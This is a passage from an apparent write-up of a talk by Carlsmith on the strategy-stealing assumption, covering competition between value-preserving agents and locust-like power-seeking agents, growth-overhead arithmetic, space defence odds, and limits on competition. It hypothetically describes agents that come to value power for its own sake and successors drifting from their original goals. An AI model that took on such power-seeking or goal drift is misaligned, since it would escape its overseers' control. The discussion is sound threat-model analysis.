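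An audience member objected that the strategy-stealing assumption is obviously false for some goals, such as finding two inputs that a large hash function maps to the same value, because an agent with that goal would behave unlike any other. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption can't hold for every goal and suggested that people ask only whether their own values are at a disadvantage. Another audience member asked whether failures of the assumption might just as easily harm bad values. Carlsmith conceded that the argument is "a little cheat-sy", because it lets one pick the most dangerous of all possible competitors. A bad agent might have scruples or weaknesses, and the most competitive values might never arise.

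How much these disadvantages matter depends on whether winning makes further winning easier, as it does in the kind of competition that most concerns Carlsmith. Suppose agents with simple goals start with 1% of all resources and care agents start with 99%, and the simple-goal agents' resources grow by 10% a year. If growth is proportional to the number of decisions an agent can make, an overhead ratio of 1.05 reduces the care agents' growth to 10%/1.05, or about 9.5%. The table shows how long the simple-goal agents would take to catch up.

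| Care agents' overhead during growth | Their yearly growth | Years until the sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | almost exactly 10% | 50 trillion |
| 1% | 9.9% | 5,100 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1,060 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 300 |
| 1,000% (a ratio of 11) | 0.9% | 53 |

A 5% overhead would therefore hardly matter over a decade but would be decisive over several thousand years of uninterrupted growth. A one-time loss would do much less damage. If the care agents lost a year of growth at the start and then grew as fast as their rivals, their share would fall only from 99% to 98.9% and stay there. If they postponed all their judging until growth ended, they would keep the full 99%, and even a ratio of 11 would only slow their use of it.

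Carlsmith describes a "gradient" that would make postponement harder to sustain. Agents that come to want power for its own sake have a slight advantage over agents that want it for something else, so competition favours them at every step. Even where no agent is fully locust-like, this pressure favours those that value power for its own sake slightly more than their neighbours do. If a care agent spent a thousand years judging its plans by how much flexible influence they gave it, its successors might no longer remember what the influence was for, unless it protected its goal as carefully as Shulman's probes protect theirs.

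The compounding stops if agents can hold on to what they have. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%. If defence does win, a faster rival can take unclaimed resources but can't invade. On that estimate, leaving locust-like agents completely unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter still called for serious precautions in case attack is stronger, and warned that a rush to launch probes could disadvantage people who want time to reflect. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about how wars in space would go.

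People could also limit the competition itself, by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by capping growth and military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this but finds it frightening, because whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant or end discovery and experiment. Another questioner pointed out that a civilisation that restrained itself might later lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed, but guessed that there are probably no aliens close enough to meet.
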